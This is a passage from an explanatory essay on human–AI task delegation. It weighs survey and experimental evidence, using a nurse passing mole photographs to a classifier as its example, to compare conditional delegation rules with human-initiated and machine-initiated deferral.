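People were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% wanted no AI at all. Trust was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. On the five-point scales, people who trusted the AI one point more wanted about half a point more automation, after adjustment for the other answers. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Concern about privacy varied a lot between areas but was not separately associated with how much people wanted to hand over.

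Some refusals may reflect doubts about how well the AI would do the task rather than a preference for control. The question assumed that the AI could do the whole task, but it might still do it badly, and the importance of trust suggests that people had this in mind. The association with fulfilment is better evidence for a separate value like k, but it is small. A one-point rise in worry went with a drop of less than a tenth of a point in automation.

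Wheeler and colleagues interpret people's written comments as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Some comments fit this well, such as a request that the AI find appointment times but ask before confirming one. But only 8.8% of the comments explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto, whereas 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. Two thirds asked for help or collaboration, which can mean many things. Only people who had accepted some automation were asked for these comments, so they leave out the views of people who wanted none.

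Two fifths of the survey's answers favoured handing over "a lot" or everything, but most respondents liked AI and used it often, and none had to live with the result of an answer. In Fügener and colleagues' experiments, where handing over a photograph affected people's pay, those who could choose freely handed over about an eighth of the photographs. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the survey doesn't predict how many moles a nurse will pass to a classifier.

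In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study of current tools, participants said how comfortable they were with delegating to AI and then worked with it. Those who were more comfortable were much more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI, but graders found their output no more valid or complete. Comfort may still have saved them effort, since they tended to report a lighter mental load, but this association was weak enough to be due to chance. Asking clinic staff whether they like a tool and feel sure of the results would reveal little about whether they hand over the right cases.

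### Rules that people write in advance

The nurse can also write rules in advance that define which cases the AI may decide, instead of deciding on every photograph or leaving the allocation to software. Lai and colleagues studied this approach, called conditional delegation, in 2022. The nurse might let the classifier decide all flat, even-coloured moles and keep the rest for herself. Software then applies her rule, so she never sees the photographs it covers.

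This is still human-initiated deferral, because she sets the boundary, but she makes the choice once for a whole group. She then doesn't have to look at each photograph in the group just to decide who should judge it. Suppose that glance subtracts 0.03 from her utility. With the earlier classifier, which is right on 95% of flat moles and 60% of raised ones, her average utility from choosing case by case is 0.65 before subtracting the glance and 0.62 after. With her written rule, she skips the glance on flat moles, and her average utility is about 0.635.

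The saving is small, but the clinic can also test a written rule before using it. If 400 old photographs fit the rule and the classifier was right on 380 of them, its accuracy on this group almost certainly exceeds the nurse's threshold of 87.5%. The clinic has nothing to test if someone relies on memory and hands over photographs when she feels unsure. The rule also doesn't depend on how certain she is about individual cases, which was the weak point of the workers in Fügener and colleagues' study.

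The enforced strategy was also a rule set in advance, but it used each worker's certainty rating, so it inherited the flaws in those ratings. A rule based on a case's visible features avoids this problem. To write a good one, though, a user needs to know how well she and the classifier each do on the group of cases it covers. In the income experiment, having both facts helped people most.

A written rule can't use what patients tell the nurse unless the clinic records it, and the nurse can't write an exception for a warning sign she has never thought of. Choosing case by case still has an advantage when such signs are common and the nurse sees the patient anyway.

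### Who should allocate the cases

The evidence favours machine-initiated deferral for the kind of task in these experiments. The gap between 87% and 74% is large, and it held for almost any worker. The pairs still averaged above 84% when Fügener and colleagues set the software's threshold anywhere between 65% and 81%.

To test the common worry that software's rule breaks when conditions change, the researchers blurred the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. New workers classified 48% of the blurred photographs correctly alone and 51% when they could hand photographs to the AI, which they did only 7.6% of the time. Software that passed photographs to people would have reached about 63% with a threshold of 50%. The researchers found this threshold by trying many on the same data, but every threshold below 95% beat both people and the AI alone.

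However, blur is a favourable test because the classifier's confidence still indicated fairly well which blurred photographs it was likely to get wrong. If a new camera caused errors but the classifier's confidence stayed at 0.98, the software would keep those cases and no person would review them.

The workers in the experiments also had no private information, because they and the AI saw the same photographs. To make up a 13-point gap, private information would have to prevent errors on at least 13 more cases in every hundred when people allocate the cases than when software does. That seems a lot for photographs of moles, where most patients have nothing unusual to report, but less so for a doctor who has the patient's full records.

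Feedback made no difference to these workers, but it helped in experiments where people could see what the AI's errors had in common. In one, workers learned which objects Marvin misjudged, and in another, with blue and green questions, most participants settled on the best plan. A photograph of a dog that looks like another breed has no such visible feature to mark it as a hard case. Feedback is therefore more likely to teach a nurse to hand over all inked moles than to teach her which ordinary moles are hard for her.

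The stakes in these experiments were also low. The average worker in the first experiment earned about 15 cents less by choosing which cases to hand over than by handing over all of them, so few had much reason to think hard about the choice. Larger rewards might lead to more careful choices, just as a larger bonus made people in the maze study check the AI's suggestions more carefully. But careful choices still require knowledge that Fügener and colleagues' workers seemed to lack, and high stakes may also raise b, the blame for accepting a wrong answer. A nurse who fears a complaint will then keep more photographs, including many that the classifier would have judged better.
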